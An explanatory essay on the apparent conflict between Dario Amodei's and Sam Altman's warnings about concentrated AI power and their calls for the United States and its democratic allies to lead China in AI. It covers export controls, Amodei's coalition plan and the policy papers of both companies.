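# Warning of concentrated AI power while urging democracies to win the AI race

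## What Amodei and Altman claim, and why the claims seem to conflict

Dario Amodei and Sam Altman head Anthropic and OpenAI, two American companies that build some of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Both men warn that advanced AI could put too much power in too few hands, and both have argued that the United States and its democratic allies must stay ahead of authoritarian states, above all China, in developing it. Critics think these positions conflict, because a large lead in such a powerful technology is itself a concentration of power, and Anthropic and OpenAI would help create that lead. Defenders reply that power controlled by voters and courts differs from power without such control.

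The warning about concentrated power covers more than dictators. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei wrote that he worries AI "cannot safely be fully entrusted to either governments or companies". Altman told a summit in New Delhi in February 2026 that "centralisation of this technology in one company or country could lead to ruin", according to The Standard's *OpenAIs Altman says world urgently needs AI regulation*. When a reporter pressed him at the same event, he also warned against concentrating power in the name of safety and said the only way forward was to "heavily democratise" the technology, according to Metro Vaartha's *I share concerns about concentrated AI power*.

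Amodei made his case for a lead in the same June essay. He argued that AI may make repression permanent, which makes it "all the more important that the world's most powerful nations are democracies", and added that there should, at the least, be strong protections against such repression. He wants a coalition of democracies that shares advanced chips among its members and denies them to adversaries. Altman made his clearest statement earlier, in a July 2024 interview for Axios' *Altman urges U.S. action to beat China in AI race*, where he said the democratic world needs "to win here, and we have the opportunity to do it". His opinion article of that week, The Washington Post's *Who will control the future of AI?* (2024), presented only two options, an AI that the United States and its allies spread or an authoritarian one.

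Altman made his two remarks about nineteen months apart, so a change of mind or emphasis might explain part of the tension between them. It cannot explain the tension in Amodei's case, because he made both arguments in one essay, a few paragraphs apart.

### The two men and their companies

Amodei and his sister Daniela led the group of former OpenAI researchers who founded Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, in 2021 with a focus on AI safety. Its revenue reached $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, and it has made nearly $900 billion in spending commitments, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic says revenue surged 1,100% ahead of IPO* (2026). Cyprus Mail's *AI safety concerns and mounting losses shadow Anthropic's landmark IPO* (2026) reports that more than half of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, each brought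 it at least $100,000 over twelve months. In November it raised $81.3 billion in the largest stock-market debut on record. The offering valued the company at $1.5 trillion, including stock options and restricted shares, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026). Goel's *Inside Anthropic's mega $64 billion IPO* reports that the seven co-founders, including Amodei, keep just over half of the shareholder votes, so outside investors cannot outvote them.

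Altman co-founded and runs OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Observers expect it to list its own shares as early as 2027. In *Our principles*, a statement from April, Altman (2026) acknowledged that OpenAI was buying "huge amounts of compute while our revenue is relatively small" and had become a much larger force in the world than it was a few years before. Whether OpenAI or Anthropic is ahead depends on the measure and the month. In the critical essay *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) judged in September that Anthropic was winning. The newsletter writer Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, treats the two companies as jointly dominant and doubts that anyone else will catch up.

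### The technology behind both claims

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time, and a frontier AI company trains such models. Amodei's arguments concern future AI that he calls "powerful AI". In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) defines it as a system that would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields. It could also do anything a person can do through a computer, including giving orders to other people and running laboratory equipment, and it could work alone on a task for hours, days or weeks. The hardware that trained it could run millions of copies, working separately or together, each at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Altman writes of "superintelligence" in *Our principles* but gives no comparable definition there.

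Amodei's image of AI as a country explains why he sees it as a source of power and not merely of wealth. If the virtual population numbered 100 million, he estimates in the June essay, its owner could assign ten million each to military strategy, drone production, weapons research and intelligence, and still have most of them left. Today, a government has to recruit, pay and persuade a workforce like that.

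Both claims rest on this premise. If AI turns out to be little more than a useful commercial product, its concentration is a matter for competition law and a national lead in it is a matter for trade policy. Amodei has said that progress may be slower than he imagines. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who shares many of Amodei's fears, replied to the January essay in *On the Adolescence of Technology*. He put the chance of powerful AI by the end of 2027 below 10 per cent, but thought the possibility serious enough to prepare for.

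Much of the policy argument concerns compute, the specialised chips and processing power that companies use to train and run their models. Researchers, including Amodei's co-founders, found that AI systems improve predictably as developers add compute and training tasks, a pattern they call scaling laws. Compute is therefore companies' most visible expense. Anthropic spent almost $9 billion on it in the first six months of 2026, according to Khaleej Times. Governments can also try to withhold compute, because chips, unlike ideas, have to be shipped across borders. They do this through export controls, which limit sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to named countries. American controls restrict China's access to the most advanced chips from Nvidia, the leading designer. Amodei credits the controls with a major part of the American lead and wants them tightened.

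The last term is recursive self-improvement, a process in which AI systems build better AI systems. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that this process was beginning across the industry and could outpace people's ability to understand and control the results. It makes both claims more urgent. If each generation of models speeds up work on the next, a lead of a few months might grow instead of shrinking, which makes second place look more dangerous. The same growth might also happen inside a single company, with few outsiders aware of it.

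### Why the race is told as the United States against China

Part of the answer is where the resources are. The United States has 74 per cent of the world's compute, according to a White House figure that Kumari's *AI slow down* (2026) takes from Fortune, and its best models remain months ahead of Chinese ones. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes Amodei's January essay, which called China "second only to the United States in AI capabilities" and the country most likely to overtake it.

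The rest of the answer is political. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces American fears of losing the race to 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. Technology executives soon found the rivalry useful. In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook told the Senate that limits on American work in areas such as facial recognition would leave the country behind its Chinese competitors. The day after attending Donald Trump's inauguration, Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, ran a full-page newspaper advertisement telling the new president that America had to win "the AI War". The article accepts that some people who describe a race with China believe in it, but points to evidence that they misread China's priorities.

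Governments now tell the story of an AI race too. Trump rejected Amodei's September essay calling for a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins". Alberto recounts that China's state-run Global Times treated the same essay as an attempt to preserve American hegemony and shut China out of AI governance. The race is partly a fact about chips and models and partly a story that companies and politicians have had their own reasons to repeat. Someone can accept the fact and still doubt that "winning" describes anything achievable.

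### Three things that can become concentrated

"Concentration of power" can mean at least three things here, and much of the dispute comes from sliding between them.

Power may become concentrated among states, when one country or alliance grows so strong that others can no longer resist it. Amodei and Altman usually raise this danger with China in mind (Altman's 2024 article also quoted Vladimir Putin as saying that the winner of the AI race would rule the world). But the danger does not depend on the winner's form of government. Mowshowitz writes that the country most likely to use AI to impose its will on others is presumably the United States. Countries outside the two leading powers may have little say, whichever of them wins. Kumari warns that if access to advanced chips, computing capacity and frontier models comes to depend on alliances, those countries could end up working within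 systems that others largely designed.

A government may also gain too much power over its own citizens. Repression has always needed many people to cooperate, and some of them refuse. Amodei gives the example of a fully automated drone army, which might carry out an unlawful order that trained soldiers would be more likely to object to. He also describes an AI that pieces together every citizen's private life from widely available information, a practice that existing civil liberties law does not anticipate. He applies the worry to democracies as well as to China and proposes legal limits on what they may do. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* raises the possibility that, by the same reasoning, Anthropic's work for American security agencies could strengthen autocracy at home.

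These two dangers are easy to confuse. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, a critical essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites Amodei's concession that the Chinese people are the most likely victims of their government's AI-enabled repression, and argues that this is a strange reason to help the United States build weapons. The objection has some force. Repression inside China is terrible, but it supports the case for an American lead only if the same government would go on to dominate other countries, or if a foreign lead would loosen its hold at home. Amodei may well have grounds for believing one of these, but that belief needs a separate argument.

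The third possibility is that companies hold the power. Amodei listed AI companies as the next tier of risk after authoritarian governments, though he found it "somewhat awkward" to say so as a chief executive. They control the datacenters, know best how to use the models, and in some cases reach tens or hundreds of millions of people every day, whom they could manipulate. He compared them with the East India Company, which took on many functions of a state. Altman wrote in April that either a handful of companies will control superintelligence or people will hold power in a decentralised way, and that he much prefers the latter. OpenAI's *Introducing AI Futures* adds that no company or oligopoly should control the economy. Amodei told a podcast that the present companies had gained their position "almost overnight, almost by accident" (reported in Fortune, 2026).

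### The puzzle

A plan that prevents one of these concentrations may produce another. Suppose a coalition of democracies tries to stop China from dominating other states by withholding chips and building AI faster, and succeeds. The coalition now holds most of the world's compute, so the imbalance among states remains, but in the coalition's favour. Its member governments have bought drones and surveillance systems for defence, which they could also use on their own citizens. The few companies that trained the models have accumulated money and expertise.

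Trying to fix one of these results can make another worse. A government strong enough to discipline the companies might later use its hold over the technology against its citizens, while companies strong enough to refuse a government are also hard for the public to control. Altman's preferred remedy is to spread AI as widely as possible, but OpenAI concedes in *Introducing AI Futures* that a world in which any malicious individual can easily harm thousands of people has not found the right balance either. *All Watched Over* (2026), a Windows on Theory blog post that its writer began after a discussion with Altman, argues that unless developers build the distribution of power into AI from the start, "we may not be able to get to a decentralized future via centralized means".

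These claims do not yet contradict each other. A person can want a strong army under strict civilian control, and can also think that nobody should hold unchecked power while preferring that a democracy be ahead if somebody must be. The claims conflict only if the lead that Amodei and Altman seek would itself be the kind of power they warn against, or if pursuing it would create that power.

That depends partly on the size of the democracies' lead. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks which capabilities Amodei's case requires them to lead in, by how much, and for how long. An advantage large enough to deter an attack is different from a decisive advantage, which would let its holder impose its will on every rival.

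It also depends on accountability. Voters, courts, legislatures and allies might restrain whoever is ahead, but some of those restraints work only because governments need people to carry out their orders, and AI could remove that need. Who would hold the lead in practice matters too. The speeches refer to "democracies", but private companies own the models and most of the compute is in one country. Karpf makes this kind of complaint about the September essay. He agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but denies that the industry should police it.

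Amodei wants companies to slow down so that safeguards can catch up, but only as far as the American lead over China allows, because he thinks a Chinese lead would itself be a grave danger. An American lead might give careful developers time they would otherwise lack, but the effort to keep it might use up that time.

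## Amodei's plan for a coalition of democracies

Amodei set out the plan in October 2024 in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay mostly about the good that powerful AI could do in fields such as biology and economic development. He called the plan the "entente strategy", after the diplomatic term for an understanding between friendly states. Democracies would secure the supply of advanced chips, keep them from adversaries, build better AI than anyone else and use it to defend themselves. They would then offer its benefits to countries that joined them, until the remaining opponents were isolated or joined too. Amodei has kept to this outline in later essays, but he has changed the terms of joining and now says much more about the danger that democracies themselves pose.

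### How the steps fit together

The plan starts with chips because its later steps depend on them. According to Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, companies in the United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands together built the technology in the most advanced chips. A coalition of those countries could supply these chips to its own AI developers and deny them to everyone else. With more chips, its developers could train more capable models and run more copies of them. In 2024, Amodei thought even a temporary advantage might be enough.

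The coalition would use that advantage to secure military superiority, "the stick", and to offer other countries a share in the benefits of powerful AI, the carrot. It would extend the offer to more and more countries if they supported its efforts to promote democracy. Amodei compared the offer to Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that shared civilian nuclear technology abroad. As more countries accepted, the worst adversaries would have fewer partners and face a stronger opponent. Eventually they would be better off giving up the competition and accepting the same offer.

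Amodei hoped for an "eternal 1991". The Soviet Union dissolved that year, leaving the United States and its allies without a serious rival, and many people believed that liberal democracy had won for good. In Amodei's version, the advantage might last because the democracies could use their AI to keep it. But victory in 1991 did not guarantee that the winners would use their position well, and a permanent advantage would remove the foreign competition that might punish them for using it badly.

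Some critics regard the entente as a plan for domination because it succeeds only when its opponents give up competing, whereas an ordinary defensive alliance succeeds if nobody attacks it. In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, Tegmark writes that the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, also uses the word "entente", but that others privately call the strategy "hegemony" or "crush China". He argues that it would harm American national security whatever one thinks of its ethics. The magazine Current Affairs attacked the division of the world into good democracies and bad autocracies, and objected that the government Amodei wants to arm had just invaded a sovereign country.

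Amodei did little to answer that objection in his 2024 account. He asked for close cooperation between AI companies and democratic governments, and for very wise choices between incentives and coercion. He placed no conditions on what the founding members could do with AI at home or abroad.

### Why denying chips carries so much weight

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to the best American ones in some respects and seemed to have cost much less. Many people wondered whether export controls still served a purpose. Amodei argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that they mattered more than before.

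Amodei's reasoning starts from the cost of training. The cost of reaching a given level of ability falls every year, by a factor of about four on his rough guess, as engineers find more efficient methods. Companies still spend as much as before, or more, to train smarter models. Cheaper training therefore doesn't reduce the demand for chips, and a company with many chips can apply a rival's efficient method on a much larger scale. DeepSeek reportedly had about 50,000 chips, worth around $1 billion. Amodei expected that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would need millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars, and that it would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027.

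Amodei wrote that if China could obtain millions of chips, the world would be bipolar, with powerful AI on both sides. Otherwise, the world would be unipolar, at least for a time, and only the United States and its allies would have such systems.

Amodei thought that in a bipolar world, even if both sides had equal AI, China could direct more talent, money and attention to military uses. Together with its industrial base, that could give it a commanding lead "not just for AI but for everything". This goes further than the usual argument against falling behind, because it implies that parity is also dangerous. In a unipolar world, by contrast, recursive self-improvement might turn a temporary lead into a lasting one.

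Amodei added in a footnote that the aim was to stop authoritarian countries from gaining military dominance, not to deny them advances in science, medicine and quality of life. But a chip that runs a drug-discovery model can also run a weapons-design model, and a country without chips can get the medical benefits only from someone who has them. His assurance therefore depends on the coalition's willingness to share, and any country that accepts the benefits would rely on the coalition for them.

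The 2025 essay justified denying chips more fully but left out most of the original plan. It did not set terms for joining the coalition or explain who would check a "commanding and long-lasting lead" held by the United States and its allies. 404 Media's *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China's Access to AI Chips Is Existentially Important* reluctantly preferred an American AI dystopia to a Chinese one, but denied that these were the only choices.

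Events since then have supported part of the argument. In May 2026 Anthropic reported that executives at leading Chinese AI companies had said a shortage of chips was a main limit on their progress. It also cited an estimate that Huawei, China's main chip designer, would produce only 4 per cent as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. Yet Anthropic's minimum estimate of the best American models' lead was only "several months". It blamed the narrow lead on smuggling, Chinese companies' use of datacenters abroad, and distillation, in which a developer trains its model on outputs collected in bulk from another company's model.

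Amodei wrote in 2025 that smugglers could hide $1 billion of trade but would struggle to hide $10 billion. American prosecutors have since charged a co-founder of the server company Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion of servers to China. That is well short of the scale he thought China would need. But distillation and rented datacenters don't require smuggling chips into China, so customs enforcement alone cannot determine whether the world becomes unipolar. Anthropic proposes closing these routes too.

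### Democracies as the second danger

A year later, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei considered who might use AI to seize or entrench power. He was looking for those with the most access to AI, the most political power to begin with, or a history of repression. In order of severity, he listed:

1. The Chinese Communist Party (CCP). It already runs a high-tech surveillance state. Amodei thinks it has by far the clearest path to AI-enabled totalitarianism.
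2. Democracies competitive in AI. They have a legitimate need for some AI weapons and intelligence tools, but could use them against their own people.
3. Non-democratic countries with large datacenters. Most of them have no companies that train frontier models, but their governments could seize datacenters on their territory and run such models there.
4. AI companies. They lack the legitimacy and infrastructure of a state, and much of what they would need to do to build an autocracy would be illegal.

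The United States is ahead of China in AI, so its lower place in the ranking is due to its record and to the safeguards that stop its army and intelligence services from acting against its citizens. Amodei gives two reasons to doubt those safeguards: they depend partly on people whom AI could replace, and some are already eroding in some democracies.

Amodei concludes that democracies should acquire AI weapons, but carefully and within limits. He calls democracies "the immune system we need to fight autocracies", but warns that, like an immune system, they could turn on the people they protect.

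The comparison suits the danger at home, since doctors treat autoimmune disease without removing the immune system, and Amodei does not propose that democracies disarm. It works less well for the danger abroad, because countries outside the coalition are not part of the body that the immune system protects. Amodei's entry on democracies concerns governments that turn their power inwards and does not discuss a democracy that dominates foreigners. Yet an argument from earlier in the same essay applies to democracies too. He writes that if one country's military controlled a "country of geniuses" and nobody else had anything similar, a war would resemble one between humans and mice.

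Amodei considers two less drastic alternatives to arming democracies with powerful AI and rejects both. The first is to rely on nuclear weapons to deter a conqueror, but powerful AI might find ways to locate nuclear submarines, manipulate the people who operate the weapons or disable the satellites that detect launches. A country might also fall to surveillance and propaganda without any clear moment at which a nuclear threat made sense. The second is to develop countermeasures, such as defensive drones and better cyberdefence, but he argues that only comparably powerful AI could supply them quickly enough and at the necessary scale.

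Amodei also rejects a stable balance of power, because several rival powers, each with its own AI, could leave one another alone while repressing their own populations, as in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. Since he rejects a Chinese lead too, he is left with democratic predominance and limits on the democracies. This conclusion follows if one accepts his view of the alternatives, but a reader who thinks nuclear deterrence will hold has much less reason to accept the risks of the immune system.

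He proposed five defences. Democracies should refuse to sell China chips, chipmaking tools or datacenters, and should use AI to resist autocracies. They should also draw a hard line against abuses at home, build an international taboo against the worst uses of AI, and closely watch AI companies. He wrote that democracies should use AI for defence "in all ways except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries". This would entirely rule out mass surveillance and mass propaganda against their own citizens.

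These limits were a real change from 2024, but the same essay also took a harder line against autocracies. In 2024 Amodei had proposed using the coalition's strength to persuade opponents to accept a bargain. By 2026 he also wanted democratic intelligence services to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside". He raised the possibility that autocracy would become an unacceptable form of government once powerful AI exists, much as industrialisation had made feudalism unworkable. A Chinese leader could reasonably read this as a threat to the regime, and would then have little reason to believe the earlier assurance that the coalition wanted only to prevent military dominance.

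### Two scenarios for 2028

Anthropic's May 2026 paper, *2028: Two scenarios for global AI leadership*, turned the argument into requests to American policymakers. In the first scenario, the United States has closed the loopholes in its export controls, and a few American AI companies lead by one to two years. When they release much more capable models in 2028, China has nothing similar until 2029 or 2030. American AI underpins the world economy, while Chinese AI companies have few customers to compete for outside a small group of autocracies.

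Anthropic describes a cycle that would then sustain itself. A commanding lead makes the United States and its allies more attractive partners. More partners mean a larger market for American AI and more countries helping to set the rules, which strengthens the lead. This is the enlargement step of 2024, now driven by commerce. The countries that join are customers as well as allies, and American companies sell part of what attracts them.

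In the second scenario, the US government fails to act and Chinese models are only a few months behind. China makes up the difference by adopting AI faster in its economy and armed forces. Huawei and Alibaba datacenters, cheaper and good enough for many buyers, spread through poorer countries and give the Chinese government influence there. Chinese military hackers gain further access to critical infrastructure in most countries, and authoritarian regimes help set the rules for AI.

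To reach the first scenario, Anthropic asks the government to tighten chip controls and fund their enforcement, to punish and deter distillation, and to promote exports of American AI. These measures strengthen the coalition, or at least its American members, but none of them limits what a democratic government may do with the resulting advantage. Anthropic writes that elected governments should be responsible for the rules on AI. It also predicts that leading systems would reflect democratic values and make repression harder, but it treats these effects as results of leadership rather than conditions for it.

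The choice of scenarios matters, even though a paper about competition with China does not have to cover every danger and Anthropic refers readers to Amodei's January essay. In both scenarios, the authoritarian government is the one that abuses AI. Neither scenario shows the United States winning the lead and its own government misusing it, although only four months earlier Amodei had ranked that kind of danger second. Neither shows the two countries remaining close and agreeing on limits. Anthropic supports talks with China on safety, but expects them to go best when the United States is far ahead.

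The requests would also benefit Anthropic, since two of them would hold back its Chinese competitors and the third would help American companies sell abroad. This does not make them wrong, but it makes it more noticeable that none of them would bind Anthropic's own government or customers.

### The terms of membership

A month later, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei set out the duties of coalition members. Besides sharing chips and withholding them from adversaries, they would adopt compatible safety rules, spread the economic and medical benefits of AI among themselves and help one another through employment crises. They would also use AI to defend one another, by producing enough drones, cyberdefences and classified computing power for the group and by sharing intelligence.

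The most important new term in the 2026 plan would require every member, including the founders, to reject AI-powered tyranny and accept limits on its own government. These would be similar to the safeguards Amodei recommends for the United States, such as a ban on using fully autonomous weapons domestically. Under the 2024 plan, a country earned its share of the benefits by supporting the coalition's efforts to promote democracy.

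The coalition would begin with like-minded democracies and later admit countries that are "less naturally aligned" but willing to meet its standards. Amodei hopes the whole world will eventually join. He does not say that new members must first hold free elections, so admission seems to depend more on how a government uses AI than on how it came to power. That is easier to accept than what he implied in January, when he suggested that autocracy might have no acceptable future. Beijing could still refuse, because it would have to dismantle surveillance it already uses against the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority in western China.

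The plan is openly coercive toward countries that stay outside. Amodei wants the coalition to make membership as attractive as possible and the consequences of refusing clear, and to "contain and outcompete" any regimes that remain committed to repression. He also complains that governments treat AI as a tool of trade policy and try to spread their own technology around the world. Anthropic had asked Washington to promote such exports in a paper in May. The two positions are compatible if the exports go to countries that accept the coalition's terms, but the May paper did not set that condition.

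Amodei does not explain who would judge whether a member had broken the coalition's rules, or what would happen if it had. He also promises that each nation would keep "full authority over its own affairs", which is hard to reconcile with binding limits on what governments do to their own citizens. The threat of losing access to chips might be enough to make a small member comply, but it would be far harder to use against the United States, the home of Nvidia and the leading AI companies.

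The United States, the country at the centre of the coalition, would not yet fully qualify for membership if members must have safeguards like those Amodei describes. He points out that American law lets the authorities buy data that people have shared with private companies and analyse it in bulk, and he wants Congress to close this loophole.

### Oversight by several governments

In a September 2026 interview for the CBS programme *Sunday Morning*, Amodei said he had always found it strange that a private company was building AI, and that he was uncomfortable with it. When the interviewer, Jo Ling Kent, asked whether he would give it up to the government, he said he would, to "the right combination of governments", according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*. He said one government could abuse AI as easily as one company could. He was unsure about "handing over" the technology but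 favoured "some kind of joint governance" by several elected governments.

Joint governance goes further than the June essay, in which sovereign states coordinate their policies but each keeps control of its own affairs. It would give other governments some say over AI that mostly sits in American datacenters. An American president who wanted to turn that AI against domestic opponents might then need foreign leaders' agreement, or at least be unable to act without their knowledge. It would do less for countries outside the group, because the member governments might all be willing to ignore their interests. Amodei did not say which governments would take part, what they could veto or how they would persuade Washington to agree.

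In the fuller transcript quoted by Lovely (2026) in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, Amodei said that joint governance "would be the work of years". Lovely, a journalist and critic of the AI industry, contrasts this with Amodei's view that powerful AI could arrive as soon as next year, and concludes that Amodei treats democratic control as a welcome extra for later. Lovely adds that a truly democratic process would begin with the question of whether to build the technology at all.

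The point about timing is strong. If AI can turn a temporary lead into a lasting one, as Amodei believes, an oversight body that takes years to create may arrive after it was most needed. Lovely is less convincing when he claims that Amodei seems unwilling to be fully subordinate to any government. In June, Amodei proposed letting the American government block the release of dangerous models, including any made by Anthropic. But he limited that power to four kinds of risk, and his answer to the larger question of who controls the technology is so far only the outline he gave CBS.

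He kept the earlier steps of the plan. In the same interview he still favoured withholding chips from countries such as China, according to the Turkish newspaper Cumhuriyet's *Anthropic'in CEO'su Amodei'den yapay zekanın gelişim hızına yönelik itiraf*. His essay of the previous day, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, has a third step in which democratic governments coordinate with authoritarian ones on safety standards, according to Mint's *'World has to work together...': Anthropic CEO Amodei backs ex-employee’s warning*. Adversaries could then agree to safety rules while still competing, whereas under the 2024 plan they came to terms by giving up the competition.

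### Has the balance shifted?

In his own writing, Amodei has added restraints to his plan for a coalition of democracies. The entente he proposed in 2024 had no rules for its founders, but by September 2026 he wanted limits on domestic use, conditions of membership and shared oversight. Anthropic's May paper does not fit this trend. The coercive side of the plan also grew over the same period, so the restraints apply to a stronger coalition.

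The restraints are also much less developed than the measures that build strength. Export controls already exist, and Amodei considers two bills in Congress, MATCH and OVERWATCH, a good first step towards tightening them. Anthropic already supplies AI to American defence and intelligence agencies. As for restraints, Anthropic has published a legislative proposal that would require outside testing of AI companies' models, but Amodei has so far offered only a list of ideas for restraining governments, and even less for limiting how the coalition treats outsiders. The clearest limit on that treatment is the January essay's suggestion that certain offensive uses of autonomous weapons should count as crimes against humanity, a rule that would presumably bind democracies too.

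Amodei's plan does not require the United States to put the safeguards in place before it withholds chips from China or builds AI weapons. A country that joins the coalition later must accept the limits to receive the benefits, but the United States already has most of those benefits. It could therefore take every step that increases its power and have the lead Amodei wants while postponing all the restraints on itself.

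Anthropic has itself tried to impose a condition of this kind. It refused to give the American military unrestricted use of its AI, and in February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk, according to CBS News' *Read the full transcript of our interview with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*.

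## Altman's call for a democratic vision of AI led by the United States

Altman called for an American-led coalition less than three months before Amodei published his entente plan. In a Washington Post article of 25 July 2024, he presented a choice between authoritarian AI and AI whose benefits the United States and its allies would spread and open to others. Ma (2024), in *Sam Altman issues call to arms to ensure ‘democratic AI’*, quotes him as saying there was "no third option".

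Altman expected authoritarian regimes to hoard AI's benefits in science, health and education to stay in power. In extracts that Axios published, he wrote that if they took the lead, they would find new ways to spy on their own citizens, build cyberweapons to use abroad, and force American and other companies to hand over user data. The United States was ahead, but he thought its rivals would spend enormous amounts to overtake it.

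Like Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028, this choice leaves out the possibility that a democracy misuses its lead, or that rivals stay evenly matched and agree on limits. It also leaves out the possibility that a few companies become too powerful, whichever country they come from. By 2026, Altman was describing that as the main danger.

### The four measures and who would gain from them

Altman wanted AI companies and the American government to develop better protection for data centres, so that hackers could not steal training data or model weights, the numbers that encode what a model has learned. This would help the companies, but the public also has an interest in it, because a rival that steals the weights gets the result of the training without paying for it. Melanie Mitchell, an AI researcher at the Santa Fe Institute, said it was ironic that Altman worried about hackers taking training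 data from OpenAI but not about OpenAI taking it from the people who created it, according to GZERO Media's *What Sam Altman wants from Washington*.

Altman called infrastructure "destiny" and argued that early fibre-optic cables had kept the United States at the centre of the digital revolution for decades. He asked policymakers to help build far more data centres and power plants for AI, and told Axios that state governments also had to do more to provide power, water and manufacturing. Companies such as OpenAI need all of this to train models and serve customers, regardless of how close China is to catching up.

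Altman used "commercial diplomacy" to mean clear rules for dealing with other countries. The US government would explain how it intended to apply export controls and foreign investment rules, and would decide which chips, training data and code companies could keep in data centres abroad. American companies could lose some sales under such rules, but they would know where they could safely expand, and the controls would hold back Chinese competitors.

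Altman's remaining proposal was a new institution to set global norms. He suggested two models: the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, and the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), set up by the American government in 1998, which coordinates the internet's system of addresses. He did not choose between them, although an inspectorate could find fault with OpenAI, while a coordinating body might do little more than agree on technical standards. He granted that finding the right decision-making body was important, but in the same sentence he said the "bottom line" was that democratic AI had a lead, which he credited to a political system that had empowered companies, entrepreneurs and academics.

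Scott Bade, an analyst at the consultancy Eurasia Group, told GZERO Media that Altman wanted to position AI as a "national champion", an industry so essential to American power that the government should subsidise it. He added that every emerging technology sector does this. In *CAIP Responds to Altman's AI Governance Op-Ed*, the advocacy group Center for AI Policy agreed with Altman about cybersecurity and export controls but thought them insufficient, and called on Congress to act more decisively on safety.

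Bade's remark explains why a chief executive would make this argument, but it doesn't show whether the country needs the power plants. Of the proposed measures, the government could have started on security and construction at once, but the one most likely to give outsiders some authority over AI companies had no settled form.

### From the op-ed to OpenAI's policy papers

In early 2025 the White House asked for suggestions for an AI Action Plan. Lehane (2025), OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, replied on 13 March with a detailed list of requests based on Altman's theme. He defined "democratic AI" by principles OpenAI had set out earlier: free and fair competition, freedom for developers and users to direct AI tools within common-sense standards, and a ban on governments using AI to amass power, control their citizens or coerce other states.

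Lehane opened the submission by quoting one of Trump's executive orders, which made it American policy to "sustain and enhance America's global dominance". He may have meant commercial dominance, but he did not explain how other countries could tell it apart from the coercion that his own principles ruled out.

He cited the race with China to support his position in several domestic policy disputes. American states were considering 781 bills on AI, and he argued that China would benefit because such laws are easier to enforce against American companies than Chinese ones. He therefore proposed a voluntary federal partnership that would protect its members from liability, including from state rules on the security of frontier models. He also wanted the government to defend AI companies' freedom to train on copyrighted work. He wrote that the race would be "effectively over" if American companies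 lost this freedom while Chinese developers had unrestricted access to data.

That claim about copyright is too strong. Having to pay authors and publishers would raise American companies' costs, and some copyright owners might refuse, but much of the material would still be available at a price. AI companies and authors would have to settle how to divide the gains even without competition from China. Calling this a matter of national security makes it harder for authors to argue their side.

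Lehane wanted to keep but loosen export rules that divided the world into three tiers. China and a small group of countries aligned with it would have no access to American AI systems. Countries that had let restricted chips leak to China would face tighter security requirements until they improved. All other countries could reach the top tier by guarding the chips well and committing to use AI in ways that gave their citizens more freedom. Lehane did not require elections, so a monarchy could apparently qualify, as it might under the coalition that Amodei proposed a year later. Lehane also described the world outside China's group as a "Total Addressable Market", a sales term for all the customers a company could win.

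In May 2025 OpenAI began promoting this idea to governments through a programme called OpenAI for Countries. OpenAI (2025) offered to help build data centres abroad, adapt ChatGPT to local languages and public services, and set up a start-up fund with each partner. In return, partners would invest in Stargate, the $500 billion American data centre project that OpenAI had announced with Trump in January, and so in "continued US-led AI leadership". OpenAI hoped to begin with ten countries or regions. Axios' *OpenAI launches global push for democratic AI* (2025) pointed out that OpenAI needed to expand abroad for its huge investments to pay off.

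In an accompanying paper on security, OpenAI was more direct about who would lead. It listed its guiding principles as maintaining "our technology leadership", building a broad coalition to promote "U.S.-built democratic AI" and keeping the most advanced infrastructure in America. The launch announcement also gave a shorter definition of democratic AI, which still barred governments from using AI to amass control but no longer mentioned coercing other states. OpenAI offered the items in that definition only as examples, so the omission may mean little. The Christian Science Monitor's *Can AI be ‘democratic’?* (2025) concluded that the term's meaning was not yet clear.

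OpenAI continued this theme for the rest of the year. In August it released open-weight models, which anyone can download, modify and run on their own machines. *Open weights and AI for all* (OpenAI, 2025) presented them both as a way to keep AI from being concentrated "in the hands of the few" and as part of the company's work on infrastructure for American allies. In another submission to the White House in October, OpenAI (2025) endorsed the view that the American lead depended on chips, data, talent and energy.

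### Altman's warnings about concentrated power

Altman's personal essays from the same period have a different emphasis. In *Three Observations*, published about a month before Lehane's submission, Altman (2025) discussed artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he loosely defined as AI that can handle increasingly complex problems at a human level in many fields. He favoured giving individuals more control over AGI, even if that meant some loss of safety, because he thought the likely alternative was authoritarian governments using AI to control their people through mass surveillance.

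He also worried in that essay that AI could upset the balance of power between capital and labour, and raised the idea of a "compute budget" that would let everyone on Earth use a lot of AI. The Decoder's *Unlimited genius for all* noted that Amodei was warning about inequality at about the same time.

In *The Gentle Singularity*, published in June 2025, Altman proposed to solve the technical problem of making AI pursue what people really want, and then to make superintelligence cheap, widely available and "not too concentrated with any person, company, or country". He did not say how much concentration would be too much. Less than a month earlier, OpenAI had promised to keep its own technological lead and the best infrastructure in America. These aims are compatible if America is only slightly ahead and everyone else has good AI too.

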